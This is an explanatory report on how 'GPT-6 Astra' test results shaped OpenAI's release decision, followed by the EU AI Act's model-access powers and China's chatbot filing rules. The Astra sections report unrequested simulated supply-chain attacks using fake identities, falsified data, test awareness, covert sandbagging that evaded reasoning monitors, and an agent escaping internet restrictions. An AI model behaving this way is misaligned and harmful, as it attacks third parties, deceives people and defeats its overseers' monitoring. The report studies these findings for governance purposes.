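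## GPT-6 Astra: how test results entered one release decision

OpenAI paused some work on GPT-6 Astra in August 2026, decided that the model posed a greater hacking risk than any it had built before, and began releasing it on 3 September. No government had ordered the company to hold the model back. OpenAI made these decisions under its own Preparedness Framework, which it adopted in December 2023, when no model was close to posing the dangers the policy describes. A bad test result usually has to take effect through a company policy like this one.

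### High and Critical

The framework covers biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI self-improvement, meaning AI that speeds up AI research. In each area a model can reach a High or a Critical level. A model is High in hacking if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-protected target. It is Critical if it can find unknown flaws (zero-days) in many well-protected critical systems and write working attacks on them without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target given only a general goal.

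The boundary between High and Critical depends heavily on judgement. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* had described High as including models that can develop working zero-day attacks on well-defended systems. Critical differs mainly in that the model can do this to many systems without human help, and the definition doesn't say how many systems count as "many".

A model rated High must have safeguards before release, and one rated Critical must also have them during development, including when OpenAI's own staff use it. In both cases the safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation based on a confidential report, and the company's leaders decide. The board can reverse their decision under the framework's April 2025 edition.

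### From suspicion to release

On 6 August OpenAI concluded from several days of internal tests that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced this the next day. The company paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training. It also encrypted Astra's saved versions and required Astra models to pass new alignment tests before staff could use them as coding agents.

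OpenAI took the first of these steps on a suspicion, more than three weeks before it confirmed the rating. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives the attack on Hugging Face as a second reason for slowing down, alongside the framework. After that attack, the company had paused some frontier training for two weeks, including some of Astra's. It held back a larger training run for future versions until 28 August.

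OpenAI's security experts produced the strongest evidence for the Critical rating. They gave Astra a goal, ordinary research tools, and the source code of a widely used browser and of an operating system's core, and let it run up to 64 copies of itself as assistants. The experts could supervise it for safety but could not give it ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on the browser, but the version it attacked turned out to lack some protections. It needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. Within 12 hours of work on the operating system, it found a way to turn an ordinary user's access into full control.

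On 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the model was Critical, which obliged the company to have adequate safeguards. It also announced that the company had met this obligation, with safeguards good enough for release.

OpenAI released Astra in stages, starting with a limited set of organisations, and paying ChatGPT users were to follow within days, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's new model aces the benchmarks* (2026). OpenAI limited advanced hacking work to a small group of testers and planned to give vetted defenders access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. In OpenAI's tests, Astra with its standard safeguards completed 2.4% of requests to write a demonstration attack, compared with 92% with Daybreak Blue access.

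Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that the safeguards may interrupt customers' legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security.

### Who tested Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, describes tests by several outside organisations.

| Tester | Access | Main result |
|---|---|---|
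| UK AISI | Astra's raw reasoning; "limited" testing time | Unrequested attacks in simulations; Astra controls its written reasoning far better than GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Apollo Research | A near-final version for three days, with visible reasoning and high usage limits for two of them | Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 36 of 100 |
| SecureBio | Pre-release and helpful-only versions, and two with safeguards | Its highest scores yet on virology questions; the safeguards refused 82.9% of requests they should refuse |
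| Irregular | Tests in sandboxes without public internet access | Astra solved 86 of 226 real-world hacking challenges, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 |
| Gray Swan, a security company | A version with safeguards | Hidden instructions hijacked Astra within 15 attempts in 8.5% of scenarios, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 27% |
| Four private red teams | Grey-box access that showed which safeguard had blocked a request | No jailbreak serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria |

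Apollo had three days for its tests, far short of the EU code's 20 business days. The card does not give the length of any other tester's period. Apollo found signs of test awareness in Astra's reasoning in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how long the model reasoned. It concluded that the low rate of misbehaviour was not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment, because the testing was short and the model often showed test awareness. UK AISI could not complete its tests of how well monitors would catch Astra misbehaving during long tasks. METR assessed GPT-5.6 Sol in June but is not among Astra's testers.

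The American government's role is harder to establish. OpenAI promised on 7 August to test the model with "relevant government agencies", and Altman later said the company had submitted it for federal review. But the card includes no results from CAISI or the National Security Agency. A blog post, *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026), places the government among Astra's first testers, but this may mean only that officials had early access.

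OpenAI's rating was stricter than Irregular's results alone would have required. Irregular saw Astra find zero-days in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* also reports that neither Astra nor GPT-5.6 Sol solved any challenge in the hardest category. A company looking for a reason to stay at High could have cited that result, or argued that one browser and one operating system are not "many" systems.

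The outside tests led to fewer documented changes in Astra. When OpenAI's automated attackers found new jailbreaks that got the model to help write attacks, the company added protections against them. It had also promised to fix whatever the four red teams reported, but they found nothing that met its criteria. The card doesn't attribute any specific change in Astra to UK AISI, Apollo, SecureBio or Irregular. For example, UK AISI had warned that up to 80% of the summaries of Astra's reasoning were missing in long hacking tests, which could weaken monitoring that depends on them. The card repeats this warning but doesn't commit OpenAI to a fix. OpenAI may have acted on such findings privately, but readers can't confirm it.

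### The supply-chain test

UK AISI's most troubling result came from a test of what Astra does when it gets stuck. The test simulated a situation in which models had recently attempted supply-chain attacks on real open-source projects, one of them during UK AISI's own tests in July. In a supply-chain attack, an intruder inserts malicious code into a component that other people's software relies on. The institute gave Astra a difficult hacking challenge in which earlier attempts had failed and an internet connection seemed to have been left on by accident. Other language models made up the response to each of Astra's actions, so nothing it did could reach a real system.

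Astra sometimes contributed malicious code to an imaginary open-source project that was not part of its task. It created fake identities to deceive the developers and made useful contributions first to win their trust. The system card reports this behaviour in 60 of 499 runs where the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 where they ruled out internet access more explicitly. The Wilson intervals are about 9% to 15% and 0.1% to 1.4%, so chance can't explain the difference. The clearer instruction prevented most of the attacks, but a host that runs thousands of tests should still expect a few.

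In the subset of runs that UK AISI examined closely, Astra always considered the scope of the task but often went beyond it anyway. It tried to ask the user for permission in 81% of cases. In 27%, it went ahead after receiving only automated replies, and its reasoning sometimes showed that it knew they were automated.

On 28 September, more than three weeks after the release began, the AI Security Institute reported that Astra did this more often than earlier OpenAI models. With OpenAI's hacking classifiers off, Astra completed an unrequested attack on an out-of-scope target in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web. Astra's rate is more than twice the 12% implied by the system card's first count, so the two presumably cover different runs or count different actions.

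Neither figure estimates how often the released product attacks anyone. Customers rarely give Astra a hacking challenge that it keeps failing, and the standard version refuses or blocks most advanced hacking. It also runs with a monitor that reads the model's reasoning and actions and can stop a task. During the test, Astra often suspected, sometimes correctly, that the environment was a simulation. If it attacks only when it has correctly concluded that it is in a simulation, the danger is much smaller. UK AISI couldn't rule this out, but noted that models from other developers had attacked real systems after wrongly saying they were in a simulation.

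The result matters more for people who use Astra with fewer safeguards, such as OpenAI's researchers, outside testers and approved defenders. It is also some evidence of what happens if the outer protections fail. OpenAI's monitor runs while the agent acts and does not approve each action first, so harm can occur before it intervenes. On some connections used by software developers, the monitor can't automatically pause the conversation.

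Astra looked much safer than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's own test of a similar temptation, although it had looked considerably more dangerous in the other test. OpenAI gave models the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, the test behind the Hugging Face attack, and planted a second, forbidden target nearby. Sol attacked the forbidden target in 55.4% of runs at its highest reasoning effort, and Astra never did.

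Both results can be accurate. OpenAI says it didn't train Astra on that trap, but it did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other training tasks. Astra may have learned to leave nearby test equipment alone without learning to leave strangers' software alone. Part of the gap in UK AISI's test may also reflect ability, because the headline rate counts completed attacks and a stronger model may complete more of the attacks it starts. Either way, the disagreement is a good reason to have a second tester. OpenAI acknowledges in the card that its result of zero is limited evidence about other tasks.

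OpenAI published the first UK AISI figures in the system card on the day of release. But its shorter *Safety overview* (2026), published the same day, calls Astra better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and mentions no outside tester's results on alignment. In *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, Gooding called the company's comparison of the two models "unintentionally comical" next to the independent findings.

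### Releasing a model that is harder to monitor

OpenAI also released Astra knowing that its reasoning had become less useful to monitors. Astra writes down less of its reasoning and can control what it writes. When OpenAI told models to write their reasoning in a particular way, such as by alternating uppercase and lowercase letters, Astra complied in 60.9% of medium-length samples, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

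OpenAI told GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra to give wrong answers on purpose to questions about dangerous knowledge, and to hide that they were doing so. A monitor that read only the models' reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate errors but fewer than 11% of Astra's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model that tried to underperform covertly. Astra did this only when instructed, and nothing suggests that it held back in the tests that decided its rating. But the finding weakens any rating that depends on a low score, including Astra's ratings of below Critical in biology and below High in self-improvement, because these ratings assume that the model was trying.

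OpenAI justified the release mainly by Astra's alignment results, which showed the model respecting restrictions more often than its predecessor, and treats monitoring as a second layer of protection. That order of priorities is reasonable, but Astra also showed awareness of being tested more often. In a simulation of everyday coding work inside OpenAI, it did so in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra still did better when OpenAI excluded the runs in which either model showed awareness. This is some reassurance, but it doesn't rule out awareness that the model never wrote down.

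OpenAI says it will not accept further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to demonstrate alignment. It doesn't say what the limit is, so people outside the company won't be able to tell when a later model crosses it.

### The model OpenAI did not release

On the day UK AISI published its findings, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Reuters' account of that report, the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Days earlier, according to the Press Trust of India, OpenAI had paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models after an agent in a training run got around its internet restrictions.

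OpenAI's leaders could decide both cases without anyone else's approval. The cases differed mainly in who held the evidence. Outsiders had tested Astra, and some of their results were unfavourable and became public. For GPT-6.1 Astra, the known evidence came from OpenAI's own tests, and the public learned of it from a newspaper. A developer that cancels a release need not publish anything like the long system card that accompanies a released model, so other developers, who may be about to meet the same fault, learn least about the models that their makers judged too risky to sell.

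UK AISI found GPT-6 Astra exceeding its scope before release, and OpenAI still released it. When OpenAI's own tests found the same general kind of failure in GPT-6.1 Astra, it stopped the release. The later model may have failed more often, or in ordinary work as well as in hacking exercises, which could justify the different decisions. But without published figures for GPT-6.1 Astra, nobody outside OpenAI can check whether it applied the same standard to both models.

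Few people were in a position to object. The outside testers and American officials had no veto over Astra, though OpenAI had limited GPT-5.6 Sol in June at the officials' request. Staff could object internally, and the Safety Advisory Group could have recommended against release. With GPT-6.1 Astra, the likely objectors were customers and investors who wanted the product, but they had no evidence to support their case. Outside assessors signed agreements with OpenAI in November, too late for either decision.

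### A rule its author can change

The best argument for developers' frameworks is that they worked here. OpenAI had defined Critical before it had a model that met the definition. Once it had the evidence, the company slowed its own work, spent heavily on monitoring and sold a restricted product, all within weeks and without a court or regulator. Few governments could have acted as fast or known as much about the model. The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that OpenAI will also give up a planned launch, although the framework may not be the reason it did so, because a failure to stay within scope is not one of the framework's levels.

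The Dukakis Institute, a think tank, objects that the company deploying the model also designed, ran and reported the evaluation. This objection understates the outside testing but describes the decision accurately. OpenAI also chooses the tests it uses as proxies for each capability level. For Astra, it retired two of its three tests for Critical biological ability and added three new ones, with provisional pass marks based partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. There is no sign that it did this to help Astra, which scored below both the old and new pass marks. One of the retired tests was defective because a label in its files gave away part of the answer. But a company that wanted a lower rating could revise its tests in the same way, and outsiders would struggle to identify the motive.

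A developer can change the rule itself, as Anthropic has done. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which plays the same role as OpenAI's framework, used to commit the company to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor and Transformer reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company can make a serious argument that stopping alone would only give the lead to a less careful rival, but the change makes its promise weakest in a close race, when a developer has the strongest reason to cut corners.

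The April 2025 edition of OpenAI's framework contains a similar exception, which allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed and then announce the adjustment publicly. These conditions would make any loosening of the requirements visible, but OpenAI would still decide whether it had met them.

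## The European Union: a legal power to demand access

Unlike UK AISI and CAISI, the European Commission can legally demand access to a frontier developer's model to test it, and can fine the developer for refusing. Both powers come from the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) and took effect on 2 August 2026. The Commission's AI Office supervises the developers.

Until August the Commission depended on developers to offer it access to their models. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that OpenAI offered it access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, but four or five meetings with Anthropic about Mythos had not led to access. A Commission spokesman avoided saying whether the Commission had asked for access.

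### Which models pose systemic risk

The Act regulates providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and which other companies can build into their products. Providers have stricter duties if their model poses "systemic risk". According to the definition reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, this is a risk that comes from a model's high-impact capabilities and could significantly affect the EU market. The effect may come from the model's wide reach, or from foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

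Nobody could apply that definition reliably to a model still in training, so Article 51 adds a numerical test. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, according to the text published by DATUREX, a German data-protection firm. That threshold is a tenth of the general one in Biden's 2023 order. The European Commission can also designate other models based on their tested abilities, their number of users or the tools they can use.

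Under Article 52, as reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. A cluster that performs 10¹⁹ useful operations a second would cross it in about 12 days. A company that plans to train a model for several months therefore knows early on that it will cross the threshold, and the Commission should hear of the model long before customers do.

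The rules cover any model with systemic risk that its provider offers in the EU, even if the model is openly released or the provider's head office is outside Europe. EUbusiness' *Brussels publishes guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models* reports that providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

### What Article 55 requires

Providers of these models have had four extra duties since August 2025. They must evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial tests; assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that arise during development; report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay"; and protect the model and the hardware it runs on from attack.

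Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, has said that the Act obliges providers of very capable models to have outside experts test them. Article 55 doesn't mention outside experts. The AI Office derives the requirement from the duty to assess and reduce risk, and the details are in the voluntary Code of Practice. A provider that hasn't signed the Code must show the Commission that it complies in some other adequate way, so it could argue that its own tests were enough.

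### Requests for information

The Commission publishes the current text of its powers online as *Article 91*, *Article 92*, *Article 93* and *Article 101*. The text includes amendments up to 27 July 2026, when the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) took effect. That law changed much of the Act's timetable but appears not to have amended these four articles.

Under Article 91, the Commission can require a provider to hand over the documents it must keep under the Act, and any other information needed to judge whether it complies. The scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the Commission, can ask it to make such a request. Each request must state its purpose, the deadline, and the fines for a false or incomplete answer. The AI Office may first hold a less formal "structured dialogue" with the provider to get the same answers.

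### Access to the model

Article 92 lets the AI Office test a model itself, after consulting the AI Board, on which the member states sit. The Office can do this if the information it gathered under Article 91 was not enough to judge compliance, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk at EU level, for instance after an alert from the scientific panel. Investigating a systemic risk doesn't require any suspicion that the provider has broken the law. The Commission can appoint independent experts to run the tests, and can require access through an interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code".

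*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, specifies the access that the European Commission can request. This includes the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, the ability to inspect and change its internal state during a test, and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. On paper, this is more than any outside tester had obtained by contract. Even METR's agreement with Anthropic, the most generous so far, excludes details of model architecture.

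The rules also address some ways a provider could weaken a test. The Commission can set minimum speeds, so a provider can't offer an interface too slow for thousands of attempts. It can also make the provider switch off any logging that would record what the testers did. This would keep test questions secret even on the provider's own machines, if the provider obeys or the Commission can check that it has.

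The independence rules may make experts harder to find. When the Commission chooses an expert, it must consider any contract the expert has had with any provider in at least the previous 12 months, as well as shared ownership, management, staff and resources. METR, Apollo and Irregular have all worked under agreements with developers within that time. Such ties don't automatically exclude an expert, but a strict reading of the rules would rule out many of the people who know how to do the job. Providers can object to an expert, but the Commission decides.

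### Orders to change or withdraw a model

Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also ask the provider to reduce a risk if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised "serious and substantiated concern". If the provider offers commitments during a dialogue, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. The article uses the word "requests", but a provider that ignores one can be fined.

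Article 93 also lets the Commission demand compliance with Articles 53 and 54, which cover matters such as documentation, copyright and a provider's representative in the EU, but it doesn't name Article 55. The Commission therefore can't simply use Article 93 to order a safety test that a provider has skipped. It would have to evaluate the model, restrict it or impose a fine.

### A €600 million refusal

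Article 101 sets the maximum fine at 3% of a provider's worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can fine a provider if it finds that the provider intentionally or negligently broke the Act's rules, failed to answer a request or answered it misleadingly, ignored a measure under Article 93, or refused access to a model.

If a provider with a turnover of €20 billion refuses access, the maximum fine is €600 million, which is 3 per cent of its turnover. The fixed sum of €15 million is higher, and therefore sets the maximum, only for companies with a turnover below €500 million.

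A €600 million fine would hurt, but it equals only about 11 days of the provider's sales. If the provider earned a fifth of its turnover in the EU, or €4 billion a year, a ban on all its EU sales would lose it the same amount in about 55 days. A provider that expected the tests to lead to a longer ban might prefer to refuse them and pay the fine. But refusing would not protect it from a ban, because Article 93 requires an evaluation before the Commission can demand that a provider reduce a risk, but sets no such condition for restricting or withdrawing the model.

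Imposing a fine also takes time. The Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages. The provider can then go to the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Article 101 mentions periodic penalty payments, which would grow for as long as a provider disobeyed, but doesn't clearly authorise them. The fine therefore works as a deterrent, but it can't give testers access to a model due for release in three weeks.

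### Models that are not yet on the market

Article 92 does not require a model to be on the market before the AI Office can test it. But the Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Placing a model on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time. Read strictly, the Act therefore gives the Commission no right to test a model that is still in the laboratory. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, from an association of privacy professionals, reads the Act this way.

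But other provisions suggest that the law covers models before their launch. The duty to notify the Commission can begin during training, and Article 55 covers risks that come from development. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) devote a section to the model's lifecycle, and PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that providers must assess and reduce systemic risks throughout it. Virkkunen also said in October that the rules cover the whole lifecycle, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

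A company's use of its own model can also count as placing it on the market. The European Commission's *General FAQ* counts use in internal processes that are essential to a service for others or that affect the rights of people in the EU. The Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that the exception for purely internal processes doesn't cover models with systemic risk. So a developer that runs an unreleased frontier model inside a product it sells in Europe has probably brought the model under the Act. It is much less clear whether the Act applies if engineers in California use the model only to write code.

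Two OpenAI models were involved in the attack on Hugging Face. GPT-5.6 Sol went on general sale the same week, so the Commission has a fair argument that the Act covered it. The other, an unreleased research model, may fall outside the definition altogether. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from testing, and no court has answered it.

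The Commission makes its strongest claim to a power over releases in its implementing rules. In urgent cases, it can take interim measures before it opens proceedings, "including preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market". There must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest, and an initial look at the evidence must suggest that the provider has broken the Act. A provider that skipped its safety tests could meet the second condition, but the Commission might be unable to use this power against a dangerous model whose provider had followed every rule.

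A provider may still release its model without waiting for an answer from the Commission, so this is not preclearance. A provider could also argue in court that the Commission gave itself a power that the legislators had not granted. The Act allowed the Commission to write detailed rules on evaluations and on proceedings for fines, but neither Article 92 nor Article 101 mentions interim measures.

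### How the Code of Practice brings testing forward

The Code of Practice partly makes up for this uncertainty, because its signatories agree to test before release. Independent experts wrote it, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French company Mistral have signed the Code, but Meta declined.

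Before it releases a model, a signatory must have a written safety framework defining the levels of risk it will accept. It must run lighter tests at chosen points during development, such as after a certain amount of training. It must then complete a full assessment that covers at least loss of control, hacking, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It may go ahead only if it judges the risks acceptable.

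For each systemic risk, the Code calls for qualified independent external evaluators in addition to the provider's own staff. A provider can do without them only if the new model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if the provider looked early, for instance with a public call lasting 20 business days, and found nobody suitable. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

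The second exception could become important because there are few good evaluators. Where no exception applies, the provider picks the evaluator, as it does in Britain and the United States. The Code's testing period of 20 business days is only guidance, so a provider might meet the requirement with a test as short as Apollo's test of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI could point to the other organisations that tested Astra, but the AI Office would have good reason to ask why Apollo had so little time.

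At release, the provider must give the AI Office a Model Report that describes the model, the risks, the tests and the safeguards, and explains why the provider decided to go ahead. It must include any reports from external evaluators or, if there were none, the reason. If the AI Office believes the provider is acting in good faith, the provider can send a shorter interim report at launch and the full one up to 15 business days later. The AI Office might therefore not see the complete evidence until three weeks after customers start using the model. The Code requires providers to test the model before release, but it doesn't give officials time to check the results before then.

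### Four months of enforcement

The European Commission says in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* that it prefers to begin with informal "technical compliance dialogues" with providers, and that it may use its formal powers if these fall short.

The European Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. One asked leading developers about safety, security, external evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The other dealt with copyright and went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data or joined the informal talks. Arab48 instead links the 30 companies, some of them Chinese, to safety. Mondaq's account is more detailed and probably right. If so, the safety inquiry covered fewer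 companies than the figure of 30 suggests.

All the companies answered. On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the summer's incidents, asking how many there had been, which had affected Europe, which models had caused them and what the companies had changed, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. Virkkunen said the two companies had filed incident reports but the Commission still lacked a full picture. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she admitted that the Commission had sometimes learned of cases from the press. She added that the companies didn't always know what their agents were doing.

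That is a serious weakness in a system that relies on reports from providers. Anthropic could not have told the AI Office in April about an intrusion it discovered in July. Fines may not help much with these incidents either, because the incidents happened before Article 101 took effect. The Commission has a stronger case for a fine if a company gives a misleading answer now.

Virkkunen said investigations were possible, but as of early December the Commission does not appear to have announced any evaluation under Article 92, so nobody has yet seen how a developer would respond to a demand for its weights.

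### Staff, contractors and places to test

In 2025 the Commission said the AI Office had more than 125 staff, but they also work on areas such as innovation policy and the rest of the Act. That year the Commission invited bids for about €9 million of outside technical help with safety evaluations. UK AISI spends several times as much every year. The Office can also draw on its scientific panel of 60 experts, and the Commission may appoint panel members to an evaluation without a separate selection process. The Commission can also set up a standing list of other experts, which would save weeks when a model is about to launch.

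The Commission also needs somewhere to run the tests. In September it said it was building its own secure test environments and was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), which cites the German technology site Heise. The Commission gave no details. It could instead test on the provider's systems, since its rules allow access to the infrastructure that hosts a model. This would avoid moving the weights but leave the provider as host.

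The AI Office is also trying to improve the evaluators that providers hire. In July it showed experts from 19 organisations a proposed system for scoring evaluators on their skills and independence, and in October it published a report on the discussion, the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Under the proposal, the provider should have no managerial, financial or operational influence over the evaluator. A public score would make it harder for a provider to choose a weak or friendly evaluator and still claim to have followed the Code.

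The Office is now considering embedded evaluators like those at Anthropic. The European Commission's *Call for participants* of 27 November announces a January 2027 workshop on what access such evaluators need, when a provider may redact or delay their findings, and whether a regulator should grade them. Hungary has gone further and proposed putting EU safety teams inside the laboratories. A team with a legal right to be there would not need the company's invitation, but the EU would have to staff it.

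### Regulatory sandboxes

The Act also provides for "regulatory sandboxes", in which a firm develops and tests a new AI system for a limited time under an authority's supervision before selling it. For example, a start-up that makes software for sorting hospital patients could agree a test plan with its national authority and find out how the Act's rules on high-risk systems apply to its product. Regulatory sandboxes are different from the sealed computer environments used to contain a model under test.

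The firm joins by choice and shares what the plan requires. If it follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith, it avoids administrative fines, though it must still pay for any damage it causes to others. The authority can suspend the tests if it finds a serious risk that cannot be reduced. The arrangement may help small firms comply with the law, but it gives officials no right to examine a frontier model whose developer does not join.

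### Capacity, secrecy and delay

The AI Office may not have the capacity to use its legal powers. Demanding employee-level access is of little use without staff who can work with a frontier model's weights, and UK AISI needed years and a much larger budget to build its tests. The Commission says it has set up the structures and skills it needs, and the Office can make up for some of the shortage by using outside experts and requesting the provider's own results. But the doubt will remain until the Office has carried out an evaluation.

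Developers worry about trade secrets and theft. The more officials and contractors can reach a model's weights, the more people a foreign intelligence service can target. When Politico asked how the Commission would protect the access that OpenAI had offered, its spokesman gave no specifics. The Act requires officials to keep secrets, and the implementing rules apply similar duties to experts and require the Commission to check their security before appointing them. Where a test happens matters more than these rules, so the Commission should ask for copies of the weights only when it can't test on the provider's premises.

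*How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) argues that access won't be enough while providers still largely decide what "safe" means, which results count as conclusive and when to stop testing. It proposes a public list of such choices. Each provider would have to disclose what it had decided, but would remain free to decide as it wished. This would cost little and would let officials compare companies, although a provider could disclose a weak standard and keep it.

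Companies may also release their models later in Europe, or not at all. The Act gives them some reason to, because most of these duties depend on a release in the EU. European hospitals and banks would then get new security tools later than American ones. But a provider doesn't need to wait for the Commission before a launch, and a careful developer would run most of the Code's tests anyway. In June it was the US government that cut Europeans off from Fable 5. Virkkunen is more worried about haste. In cash's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, she says competition may push companies to sell products they haven't tested enough, and that a company that calls its own system very dangerous shouldn't put it on the market.

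A developer that stays out of Europe to avoid the Act gives up its European sales, so few large developers are likely to stay out for long. If one did, the AI Office would have little power over its models, even though those models could still break into European computers.

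## China: testing and filing required before public launch

In China, a company normally cannot offer a chatbot to the public until officials have tested it and accepted the company's filing. This is close to preclearance, which neither UK AISI nor CAISI can impose and the EU has not adopted. The national internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), runs the system with its provincial offices. They test mainly whether a model's answers are acceptable, above all politically. A successful filing therefore provides little evidence about whether the model could help someone build a weapon or break into a network.

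### Which services need a filing

The legal basis is the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which the CAC and six other central government bodies issued. The Measures took effect on 15 August 2023 and cover anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. They exempt companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering it to the mainland public. A developer can therefore train a frontier model and use it internally for months without filing anything.

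Article 17 requires services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to undergo a security assessment and make a filing. In practice, the phrase covers nearly every public chatbot and image generator, though it sounds limited to news sites and social networks. Officials may also apply it to some products meant only for businesses, according to *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, a pseudonymous account by Bit Wise based on interviews with Chinese lawyers in spring 2024.

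The filing duty depends on who controls the model. A company needs a full filing if it trained its own model, changed another model's weights, or runs an open model on its own machines, according to AppInChina's *What is China's AIGC Filing?*, a guide from a company that sells help with filings. A company that only sends its customers' questions to a model with an existing filing, such as a travel agency adding a chatbot, usually needs only a simpler registration with the provincial office. If a foreign service breaks the rules, the CAC can have other agencies block it.

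The Measures don't say that a company must file before launch. Article 17 refers to earlier rules on recommendation algorithms, which let a company file up to 10 working days after its service starts. Officials kept that procedure and added a much stricter one for generative AI. One lawyer told Bit Wise that "practice started first, and then formal law-making may follow later."

### From self-assessment to publication

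A developer usually begins with the older algorithm registration, which is largely a formality. For the full filing, the developer then tests its own model and submits a self-assessment, its user agreement, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions.

The developer also creates test accounts so that the provincial office can test the model before launch. The Decoder's *China orders AI companies to align their models with socialist values*, which follows a Financial Times report from July 2024, says that many of the test questions concern politically sensitive subjects and President Xi Jinping. Officials also visit companies' offices to examine training data and security procedures. If the model's answers don't satisfy the officials, the developer adjusts it and tries again. According to *Thousands of Companies Are Driving China's AI Boom*,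 the provincial office forwards the application to the CAC, and the service appears on the public list only after the CAC gives final approval.

The developer hosts the model, and the officials bring their own questions. Some lawyers told Bit Wise that the CAC had outsourced tests to other organisations, which they did not name. Some lawyers said that provincial offices run tests themselves, while others said that these offices only pass on documents. Practice may differ between provinces.

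A test account gives black-box access. The text of Article 19 goes further, requiring providers to explain their training data and algorithms and to give inspectors "necessary technical, data, and other supports". Officials could perhaps use this wording to demand a model's weights or a version with reduced safeguards, but none of these sources mentions such a demand. Officials need only the version meant for release to find out what a chatbot will tell the public.

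No official figures show how long the process takes. Tech Jacks Solutions, a consultancy, estimates three to six months for a full filing and two to three months for a registration. One company in Hangzhou failed its first review and passed the second after months of adjustments, according to TrendForce.

### The numbers in the standard

The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), numbered GB/T 45654-2025, is the current test standard and took effect on 1 November 2025. It lists 31 risks. Eight come under "socialist core values", including incitement to subvert state power, separatism, terrorism and pornography. Nine concern discrimination. The others cover commercial violations, harm to individuals' rights, and answers too inaccurate or unhelpful for sensitive uses such as medicine.

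| Question bank | Minimum size | Sample tested | Result needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions on all 31 risks | 2,000 | At least 1,000 checked by people and 1,000 by software | At least 90% acceptable answers in each check |
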